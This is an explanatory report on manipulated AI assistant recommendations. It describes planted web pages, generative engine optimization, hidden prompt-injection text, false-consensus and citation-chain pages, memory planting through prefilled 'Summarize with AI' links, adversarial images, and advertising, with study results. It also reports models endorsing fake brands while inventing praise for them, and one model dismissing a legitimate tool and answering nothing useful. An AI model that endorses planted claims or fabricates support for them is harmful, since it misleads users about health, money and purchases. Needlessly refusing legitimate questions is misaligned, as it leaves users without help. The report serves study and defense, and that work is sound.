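# Manipulated AI recommendations in health, finance and public safety, and why people take them for neutral

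## What is a manipulated AI recommendation, and where can the manipulation enter?

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that runs on a large language model and answers questions in conversation. People use assistants for advice as well as facts, such as which treatment to ask a doctor about, where to put their savings, or whether to leave home when a wildfire is near. A manipulated AI recommendation is advice from an assistant that someone has deliberately shifted to serve their own ends without the user's knowledge. The manipulator may be a seller, a fraudster, a state or the company that runs the assistant. The user sees a fluent answer in the usual tone, and may see nothing wrong with it.

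### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

Long before anyone asks a question, developers train a model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns associations between words, and so between needs and products. They then tune it on sample answers and on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better than the other.

The operator of an AI assistant (the company that offers it, or a business that builds its own product on the model) puts hidden instructions before the user's question. These set the model's role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking that gives every instruction a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults. If the user has switched memory on, the model may also receive saved notes from earlier conversations.

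A search-based assistant also fetches web pages. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may follow up with narrower ones. Saved notes can also shape the queries. If a user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. The assistant may also answer without searching. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for brand recommendations in 42 product categories with web search available, and the model did not search for any of them.

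In the last step, the model writes the answer a fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random from the likely continuations. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes the whole process, in which a user enters a question x and the system uses pieces of information z₁ to zₙ to produce an answer y. Anyone who can add or alter one of the z's can influence y.

The user sees very little of z. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent shopping questions to OpenAI's model through its API. The search step returned about 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. Even then, a citation does not prove that the page shaped the advice.

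### The points of entry

| Where influence enters | How it works | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | False or slanted text becomes part of what the model learns (data poisoning) | The developer, or anyone whose text reaches the training set |
| Operator instructions | Hidden text tells the model what to favour or leave out | The operator |
| Advertisements | Paid material appears beside the answer, or among the material the model works from | Advertisers, through the operator or a connected tool |
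| Memory | A planted note tilts later conversations (memory planting) | Companies or fraudsters who get the user to click a prepared link or open a prepared file |
| Web pages | A fetched page carries false claims, or text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection) | Anyone who can publish online |
| The user's own device | Software alters the question or the answer on its way | Makers of adware and malicious browser extensions |

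These routes differ most in the access they require. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) points out that poisoning training data requires getting text into the training set, and poisoning a company's private document collection requires write access to it. An attacker who works through the open web only needs a page that ranks in an ordinary search. Developers know about this exposure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, lists among the risks it tries to limit an assistant that wrongly follows malicious instructions hidden in a website.

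Operators, at the other extreme, have full access and need no tricks. Advertisers can also reach an assistant through the outside tools it calls; *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that serve advertisements this way. The entry for the user's device is based mostly on analogy. Microsoft's security researchers compare memory planting with adware, unwanted software that shows advertisements in a person's browser, because both sit on the user's end and keep promoting the same brands. Software that can rewrite a web page could presumably rewrite an assistant's answer too.

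The remedy depends on who is behind the influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) separates paid advertising, a platform's favouring of its own products, and steering by outsiders without the platform's cooperation. All three can look alike in the AI's answer. The paper proposes disclosure rules for paid advertising, competition law for self-favouring, and better security against outside steering.

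### Testing the definition

The word "shifted" implies a starting point. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences, c the context of the conversation and π the intervention, such as a planted page or a paid placement. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends x with the intervention in place, and the second is the chance without it. The difference between them is the size of the shift. The shift counts as manipulation only if someone intended it to serve their own ends and the user is unaware of it. Four cases are hard to classify under this definition.

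An assistant makes an honest error when it relies on outdated sources and recommends a drug combination that newer guidance warns against. The advice is wrong but not manipulated, because nobody tampered with it. If the assistant had taken the same sentence from a web page where a supplement seller had planted it, the advice would be manipulated, even though the text and the harm could be identical.

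**Models can pick up a brand preference in training.** When asked to name a running shoe brand, models answer Nike, but they recommend Brooks. In autumn 2026, Parikh asked 102 models both kinds of question about 42 product and service categories. In 26 categories, the brand they recommended most often was different from the one they named most often. Banks were one such category, where models named Chase most often but recommended Ally Bank. In three models whose developers publish every training stage, the preference grew by 11 to 24 percentage points when the developers trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet among 260,000 such pairs for one of the models, only three preferred answers named the favoured brand. Parikh suspects that the models used to grade the answers passed on their own preferences. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues,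 2026) found that Gemini and GPT models markedly favoured American brands and culture, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced.

If nobody intended these leanings, they are bias and not manipulation, but intent is hard to see from outside. When Parikh asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Anthropic's own Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. That difference could come from a deliberate choice or an accident of training. If a developer discovered such a leaning and kept it because it was profitable, that would be manipulation.

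**A labelled advertisement.** OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, has since extended them to 31 European markets. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that the advertisements are labelled, separate from the answer and have no influence on it. An advertisement that meets these conditions is not manipulation, because the user can see that it is an advertisement. But OpenAI sells the advertising space, and checking its promise would require comparing answers with and without the advertising. Wu and Bao distinguish these separate advertisements from "generative" ones, in which sponsored text is added to the material the model works from and appears as part of its advice. This is manipulation if the advertisement is unlabelled. It is less clear whether a label changes that, since, as Qiu and Mei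 note, a reader who recognises a paid mention still cannot see which product would have appeared instead.

**A truthful page optimized for AI search.** Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. Some writers, including Luo and Chen, use the term only for fake content, but much GEO is honest. For example, a clinic might add statistics and quotations to its page because assistants tend to use those. The definition of manipulation is too broad if read literally, because it covers this clinic, which acts on purpose, for its own benefit and without the patient's knowledge. It would also condemn every well-written brochure. A fairer test is whether the page would lose its influence if the user saw how it worked. A clear statement of true and relevant facts under the clinic's own name passes this test. A page presented as an independent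 review when it isn't one fails, as does text that only a machine is meant to find. Truthful pages that leave out inconvenient facts remain a matter of degree.

### From planted material to harm

People easily confuse three beliefs about advice: that it is correct, that it is neutral, and that it is safe to act on. If a bank's assistant recommends the bank's own fund and that fund is the cheapest available, the advice is correct but not neutral. The outdated drug advice above was neutral, in that it served nobody's interest, but it was wrong. A standard adult dose can be both correct and neutral, and still be dangerous for a reader with kidney disease. Manipulation primarily affects neutrality, but a user who believes that nobody's interests shaped an answer also has less reason to check whether it is correct or safe. A survey question about "trust" can measure any of the three beliefs, which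 matters for research on the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine must be more objective than a person.

Between a planted claim and a harmed person lie four links. The assistant has to meet the material. It has to endorse it, which means presenting the claim or product to the user as its own recommendation. The user has to believe the advice, and then act on it. The share of questions that end in a manipulated action is roughly

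P(meets) × P(endorses, if it meets) × P(believes, if endorsed) × P(acts, if believed)

and evidence for one factor is not evidence for the next. Most security tests measure only the second. Researchers hand the model a planted page and record what it recommends, which leaves open how often such pages turn up in real searches. Suppose an assistant endorses planted claims in 70% of tests, but meets them in one real question out of a hundred. Fewer than 1% of its answers then carry the planted advice. Across a very large number of questions that is still many people, but it is a different finding from 70%.

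### Success rates and baselines

Tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the assistant gives the recommendation the attacker wanted. The number means little without a baseline, the rate at which the same recommendation appears when nobody interferes. Luo and Chen's test of June 2026 handles this neatly. They took real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand on some of the pages with an invented one, and counted how often twelve models recommended the invention:

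fooled rate = fooled answers ÷ (number of models × number of products)

With no pages, the fake brand appeared in 5 of 1,680 trials (0.30%). With the original pages, it appeared in none of 275. The altered pages therefore caused almost all of its appearances in the main test. Luo and Chen also checked that the models were endorsing the brand rather than warning against it, and found that 99.0% of the 1,154 manipulated answers placed it in the numbered list of recommendations.

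The baseline, or how often a brand is recommended without manipulation, is easy to set for an invented brand because it should be close to zero. It is harder to set for a real product. Suppose a brokerage appears in 30 of 100 ordinary answers, and in 45 of 100 after it plants some pages. That is a shift of 15 points, but two out of three answers that now recommend the brokerage would have named it anyway.

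Rates from different studies are rarely comparable either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates can be compared only if the studies estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Two tests differ in the same way if one counts any mention of a product as success and the other requires first place in the list.

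### How much ordinary answers vary

Outside the laboratory, baseline recommendations vary. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above some search results) 117 product questions, three times each. Real users had previously typed these questions to chatbots. The researchers did not tamper with anything, though others may have planted some of the pages the assistants found.

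The overlap score for each pair of repeated answers is the number of products in common divided by the number of different products across both. The average was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. Two lists of five products would score about the same as ChatGPT if they shared one or two products, and about the same as AI Overviews if they shared three. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews.

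The tone of the answers did not reflect this. When recommending a product, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of these answers. Its sources also varied. Three requests produced an average of 5.56 different websites, compared with 2.65 for a single request.

The audit covers general questions about physical products, asked from the Netherlands by users who had not logged in, and AI Overviews appeared in only 134 of 351 searches. It does not establish that advice on medicines or pensions varies as much. Where answers do vary like this, manipulation is harder to detect. Asking again and getting a different product tells a user nothing about manipulation, since answers also change without it, and getting the same product twice tells them little more. Wu and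 Bao predicted that regulators may be unable to reproduce an improper answer or even verify that it occurred.

Investigators need to repeat a question more times than most people would guess. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) simulated audits of brand recommendations and found that five runs of one question on one model would reveal even a large difference only 15 to 19% of the time. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. Żatuchin has ties to a company that sells such audits, and the paper's second version withdraws several results of the first, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Results can also depend on where investigators ask the question. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's public website and to OpenAI's programming interface, less than a second apart, the two sets of cited websites overlapped by only 12% on average. Many tests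 of manipulation use programming interfaces, so their results may not match what the public sees.

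## How do planted web pages change what an assistant recommends?

On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), showed how a nonexistent product can get into AI recommendations. An industry insider made up the product for CCTV's reporters. It was a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and entered the false specifications. The program soon produced more than ten promotional articles with invented customer feedback and ratings.

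According to CCTV's own text, which the news site Huanqiu reposted as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, the insider first published two articles on his own social media accounts. Two hours later, he asked one assistant about the Apollo-9 by name, and it repeated the invented features and judged the wristband suitable for older users. Over three days he published 11 more articles, presented as eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. When he then asked for a smart health wristband without naming a brand, two assistants placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. This process is slower than the one news reports often describe, in which assistants recommended the wristband within hours. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, and Luo and Chen give the faster version.

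It therefore took hours to get an assistant to describe a fake product and days to get it recommended. The demonstration proves that live assistants can repeat false claims from planted pages, but not how often they do, because CCTV's text omits which assistants the insider asked and how many of them ignored the wristband. According to Cheng, ByteDance replied that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said that the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model was unaffected, which leaves open whether Qwen repeats false claims from pages it finds in a search.

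A small test outside China worked even faster. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked tech reporters by how well they eat hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking. That speed suggests Gemini found the page through a search rather than learning it in training, despite Schneier's title. The test was also easy because hardly any other pages cover the subject.

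### The trade in AI answers

The Liqing software is part of an established industry called generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO providers try to get a client's brand into an assistant's answer, rather than high in a list of links as in search engine optimization. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, describes the usual procedure. The provider and the client choose which assistants to target and identify questions that buyers are likely to ask. The provider then plans articles about the product's features and chooses websites to carry them. It asks the assistants the questions before and after the articles appear, and considers the job done once a previously missing brand starts to show up in the answers.

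Three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026). One provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put any of them in an assistant's top three, though that is a sales pitch. It also said it has to keep publishing because the assistants' algorithms change every week. Many of the buyers are small brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are especially keen because their profit margins are high and their industries have few settled standards.

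Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told the Beijing Youth Daily that what GEO operators do is like giving the model a doctored reference library. If a claim recurs often, in tidy formats and from seemingly different sources, the model is likely to present it as a consensus. The newspaper found that the GEO trade had continued after the broadcast under milder names such as "source management". On 17 October the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation. Xun Kong (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that a developer can announce a filter without being able to recognise every manipulation.

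### Swapping the brand on real pages

Luo and Chen used a controlled brand-swapping test, FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments), to measure how often planted pages succeed. It covered 225 products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants. For each product, they saved ten pages from a live search in April 2026. In the main test, they altered the top three pages but kept each page's address, position and surrounding text. They asked each of the twelve models for five recommendations based on the ten pages. Most of the testing was in Chinese.

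The invented brand appeared in 13.3% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model, and 73.8% from Ministral-3R, a small open model that was the least resistant. The average was 42.7%. When the brand appeared, it ranked first 57% of the time. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand in 40.4% of cases, three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

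The differences between categories were just as large. On average, the models recommended an invented restaurant in 81.7% of cases, an invented supplement in 60.0% and an invented skincare product in 56.7%, but an invented phone or computer in only 22.8%. Luo and Chen attribute this to the models' prior knowledge. They asked six models to list brands without giving them any web pages, and measured how far the lists agreed. In categories where the lists agreed more, the models recommended invented products or businesses less often (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). Most models can name the same few phone makers, which an unknown name has to displace, but they share no such list of restaurants in Shenzhen. A repeat of the test in English, with ten products in each of three categories, produced the same order: 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San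 Francisco.

Luo and Chen also tested a single altered page in each of the ten positions, using only six open models and only digital products, which are among the hardest to fake. In first position, the page fooled the models in 2% to 27% of cases. In any lower position, the average was between 1% and 4%. Altering more pages fooled the models much more often. The open model GLM-4.6V-Flash recommended the fake in 27% of cases with one altered page, 58% with three and 100% with all ten.

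First place matters even more because outsiders can often write the page that holds it. In Luo and Chen's searches, at least 52.4% of first-place results were forums, question-and-answer sites, blogs and other pages where anyone with an account can post, about twice their share in second or third place. These pages rank highly because of the site's reputation, even when an outsider wrote the text.

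Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but two open models recommended fewer fake brands when Luo and Chen switched it off. The rate dropped from 56.9% to 38.7% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 80.4% to 71.6% in GLM-4.6V-Flash. The size of the effect is doubtful, however, because the same models scored 45.8% and 73.3% in the main test with reasoning on. Compared with those scores, the drops are only about 7 and 2 points. Long reasoning also sometimes helped. When a model mentioned the fake brand and rejected it, its reasoning typically ran to about 8,000 characters, compared with 1,400 when it recommended the fake. Brief reasoning may lead a model to rely more on the planted pages without examining them closely enough to detect the fake.

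The models also added praise that did not appear on the altered pages. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the fake brand Langyu, saying that technical communities often recommended it and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation. Phrases like these were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended a fake as in those that did not. A user who reads the reasons before deciding may therefore find supporting claims that the model made up.

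### False authority, false consensus and hidden text

The problem extends beyond brand swaps on shopping pages. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (June 2026) asked 13 models 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. In their test, SearchGEO, each model could run any number of searches and received up to ten results per search. The researchers set up the first search to return planted material. Related follow-up searches could return it again, but unrelated ones returned only genuine pages.

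Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of manipulation, one of them in two versions. In one example, the attacker wants to sell an invented supplement for type 2 diabetes.

| Manipulation | What the assistant finds | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: instructions | Text that human visitors cannot see, telling the assistant to promote the product | 0.3% |
| Hidden text: "facts" | Text that human visitors cannot see, reporting a favourable study | 2.4% |
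| Misleading summary | A search summary that praises the product, above a page that never mentions it | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that looks like the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different types that agree without citing one another | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An authoritative-looking page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

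An AI judge decided whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. A recommendation counted as an endorsement even if the answer also told the user to consult a professional. Without planted pages, none of 572 answers endorsed the claim. With them, the endorsement rate across all the manipulations was 13.4%. Rates by model ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%.

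Hidden instructions almost always failed. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to recognise and refuse commands that arrive from outside, whereas a false study contains no command to refuse. Instead, they suggest, the model treats the study as evidence and draws the conclusion itself. Gemini 3 Flash's results fit this explanation. It endorsed the product in 1 of 44 cases (2.3%) when the hidden text gave orders and in 8 of 44 (18.2%) when the same hiding places held false facts. These numbers are small, though, and most of the other models ignored both versions. Visible pages that imitated authority or agreement were much more effective than either kind of hidden text.

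The appearance of independent sources persuaded the models. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, false consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single forged authority barely raised the success rate. An attacker can write all three seemingly independent pages in an afternoon, and nothing in the text reveals their common origin.

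Averaged over all the manipulations, attacks succeeded in 22.0% of cases in consumer IT, 19.4% in law, 6.9% in health and 5.2% in finance. Models may have firmer standard advice to draw on in medicine and investing, much as they have firmer knowledge of phone brands. But the low averages include hidden text, which hardly ever worked, while citation chains succeeded in 23.1% of health cases and 18.2% of finance cases. Results also varied widely by model. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the planted claim in 19.7% of health cases and 24.2% of finance cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. With only 11 questions per subject, one unusual question can noticeably change these figures.

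Attacks that won no endorsement sometimes still changed the advice. A second judge scored each answer from 0 (full agreement with a reference answer) to 1 (full adoption of the attacker's claim). Among the citation-chain attacks that won no endorsement, 15.0% moved the score by at least 0.3 from that of the same model's answer to the same question without planted pages. A shift of that size might mean that the product now appears as one option among several. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's claim, but its answers shifted this far in eight of 264 cases.

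Resistance also depended on the task. Chen and colleagues tried ten questions about "skills", which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. With three planted pages promoting a made-up skill, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it all ten times and gave the command to install it, though it had resisted nearly everything in the main test. A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by rejecting true information along with false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the made-up skill all ten times, but without any planted pages it also failed to give a useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight of them it dismissed OpenClaw itself or the possibility of adding skills to it.

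### Why the two tests disagree

Four models took part in both tests, and their order comes out almost reversed.

| Model | FORGE: brand swapped on real pages | FORGE: wholly invented pages | SearchGEO: all manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 24% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 85% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 99% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 56% | 31.4% |

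The middle column suggests part of the explanation. On a subset of 75 products, Luo and Chen replaced the top three pages with complete fake reviews, which are closer to what Chen and colleagues planted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the twelve models to then recommend fewer fakes, down from 47% to 24% on the same products. Gemini 3 Flash went from 19% to 56%. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining sources, but a genuine review with one name changed contains no such clue. Claude seems good at spotting fabricated pages, while Gemini 3 Flash seems good at dismissing an unfamiliar Chinese brand but poor at doubting a well-made article.

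Language explains some of the remaining difference, because SearchGEO was in English and FORGE was first run in Chinese. When Luo and Chen repeated their brand swaps in English, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake product in 70% of cases for both phones and skincare, up from 7% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate for skincare fell from 80% to 30%. Both changes bring FORGE's results closer to SearchGEO's, though each English figure is based on only ten products. Claude still recommended the fake in almost half of the English cases, so language cannot explain its zero rate in SearchGEO.

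The form of the question probably matters too. FORGE's prompt required five products from a fixed set of pages, so the fake brand needed only one of five places, and the model had little opportunity to decline. SearchGEO's questions allowed any answer, and the model could search for more evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched at least twice in 95.5% of cases. But searching alone does not protect a model, since Gemini 3 Flash searched slightly more on average and did worst.

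Subject matter doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be more careful with questions about health or money than with shopping, but it recommended an invented supplement for ten of FORGE's 15 supplement questions, and SearchGEO's health questions also included supplements. Chen and colleagues' stricter definition of success cannot explain much of the difference either, because nearly all the fake brands Luo and Chen counted appeared as numbered recommendations.

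A third test gives another reason to doubt that Claude is immune, despite its zero. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tried to lift a real business to first place in a model's recommendations by editing one page that already mentioned it. An automated attacker revised the page up to 20 times, using the model's previous answers as feedback. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials against Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and the successful edits worked again in about 80% of fresh sessions. As in SearchGEO, plain claims about rankings generally worked better than instructions. The attacker had an easier task than in the other two tests, because the business was real and the model could not search for other pages. But FORGE and SearchGEO did not tune their planted pages to the model being tested, which a determined seller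 could do.

**Does rank matter?** Luo and Chen found that a single altered page had little effect below first place. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position: false consensus succeeded in 77% of cases with the planted pages at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Both results can be true, because Chen and colleagues moved three agreeing pages together and tested only Gemini 3 Flash, which was not among Luo and Chen's six models. A single page may need to be first to have much effect, while three agreeing pages may influence the answer from any position. Position probably still matters somewhat with several pages, at least in the open models. When Luo and Chen tested a defence that moved publicly writable pages to the end of the list, the fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%.

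Running FORGE's altered pages through SearchGEO's search agent would distinguish between most of these explanations. Until someone does, users can't rely on either ranking of models to identify the safest assistant. Both tests also measure only endorsement, the second of the four links from planted claim to harm.

### User posts and altered images

Deep-research agents, which run many searches and compile a long report, read far more pages than an ordinary assistant and so are more likely to encounter a planted one. Caville and colleagues mention two projects from 2026 that target assistants that browse this way. WARP misleads deep-research agents through a page that accepts user posts. EcoGEO coordinates several pages to influence both which ones an agent visits and what it recommends. Neither requires the attacker to own a reputable website. A post on a popular forum benefits from the forum's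 reputation, which is how so many such pages ranked first in Luo and Chen's searches.

Images can also mislead an assistant. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing unusual, but the model identifies them as something else. In the demonstrations, one assistant said it was safe to take a drug during pregnancy that can harm an unborn child, and another picked the attacker's watch out of three. The attacks worked on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the model is correctly describing what it has mistaken the image for.

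Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 22% to 100% for attacks that disguised people's identities or slipped explicit images past filters. These rates do not measure how often false advice about drugs or products would get through. The attacker also has to supply the picture. A seller can easily do this by uploading photographs to a shop listing, but it is much harder when a patient photographs her own medicine.

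## How can saved memories and advertisers change what an assistant recommends?

Companies have begun trying to plant notes in AI assistants' memories, mostly through website buttons marked "Summarize with AI". An assistant can bring a planted note into any later conversation, whereas a planted web page can affect an answer only if the assistant finds it.

### How a company plants a note

Microsoft's security researchers described the method in February 2026. It takes one click from the user.

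1. A company puts the button on its website or in an email. The button is a link to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, with a request already written into the web address.
2. The reader clicks. The assistant opens in the reader's own account and receives the request as if the reader had typed it.
3. The request asks for a summary of the article, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
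4. If the assistant complies, it saves the note alongside the reader's real preferences.
5. Weeks later the reader asks for advice, and the model receives the note together with the question. The answer may now favour the company.

The reader gets the promised summary and has little reason to suspect anything else. The link's address shows the full request, but few people read a long address before clicking.

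This method may work better than the hidden web-page instructions that Chen and colleagues tested, because the request appears in the user's message, which the model is supposed to follow.

### Fifty attempts in sixty days

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct attempts to plant promotional notes, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. A health service wanted assistants to remember it as a source of expertise, and a financial blog wanted to be their go-to source on cryptocurrency. The most aggressive companies tried to save whole passages of marketing copy. The companies needed no technical skill, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons.

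These figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count may also be too low, since it would miss any button that never circulated by email.

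The harms in Microsoft's report are hypothetical scenarios, which Microsoft labels as illustrations. In one, a business owner asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, follows the advice of an assistant with a planted note, and loses the business. In another, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant doesn't mention the unmoderated chat. These scenarios are easily mistaken for real incidents. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the harm as real and gives the number of companies as "over 50".

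A planted note would plausibly have some effect, since genuine notes can change what ChatGPT searches for. A note that calls a website trustworthy might only lead the assistant to cite the site more often, rather than recommend a product, but that still matters if the site's pages promote one. Saved marketing copy is a more direct way to promote a product. Measuring either effect would require asking the same questions many times on two accounts that are identical except for the note.

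### Paying the operator

Memory planting bypasses the operator, but advertisers can also buy influence directly from the operator. How much this can change the advice depends on what the model reads. The model doesn't see a separate advertisement when it writes its answer, but it reads a generative advertisement and works it into the answer. Operators can also use hidden text, called a promotional instruction, to tell the model to favour a sponsor.

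Operators of the big assistants that carry advertising say they keep ads separate from answers. The table combines Qiu and Mei's May 2026 survey of operators' public statements with later news about ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Assistant | Advertising | Operator's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | Labelled, separate, and without influence on answers |
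| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers, with a line explaining the link to the conversation | Separate from the answer; the whole conversation helps select the advertisement |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Google's existing advertising auctions select the advertisements |
| Google Gemini app | None yet | No plans in January 2026; hiring to build advertising by December |
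| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Conversations may shape the advertisements people see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings, with purchases inside the assistant | Companies cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No advertisements, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placements |

Companies' positions on advertising can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) described a vacancy at Google DeepMind for an engineering director to develop a system that would use several messages from a conversation to choose relevant advertisements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according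 to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). By 21 October 2026, ChatGPT advertising had expanded to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI says it separates advertisements from answers. One system writes the answer. Another, with its own models and code, turns the conversation into search queries, finds candidate advertisements and filters them. An auction then sets the placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement, much as Copilot adds a line of explanation. Although the answer is produced separately, the user therefore still reads AI-written text about the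 sponsor, and may not notice where the answer ends and the advertisement begins.

### Health and finance

When OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, it promised that they would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The promise applied "during our test", and its examples did not include finance. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) criticised OpenAI's assurances on advertising as "vague and easily reinterpreted". It is unclear, for example, whether a question about borrowing money for surgery counts as a health question.

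By August, OpenAI was allowing some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). This does not necessarily break the February promise, because rules about which products companies may advertise are separate from rules about which conversations may carry advertisements. A health company's advertisement could, for example, appear below a question about travel.

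Keeping advertisements away from sensitive conversations also requires software that reliably recognises those conversations, and there is some reason to doubt that it can. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that SE Ranking, a marketing-software company, found that 14.35% of ChatGPT's advertisements had no connection to the user's question. In the "News & Politics" category, the share was above half. One of the advertisers was BestMoney, a financial technology platform.

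### Has anyone checked?

Emma Lurie and three colleagues published an audit of ChatGPT's advertising in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and ethnic groups. They collected 3,602 advertisements in more than 127,000 conversations, fewer than three per hundred. The advertisements were clearly separated from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

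Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to a drop of roughly 45% over $30,000. The researchers could not determine why from their audit, and they do not claim that OpenAI targets poorer people.

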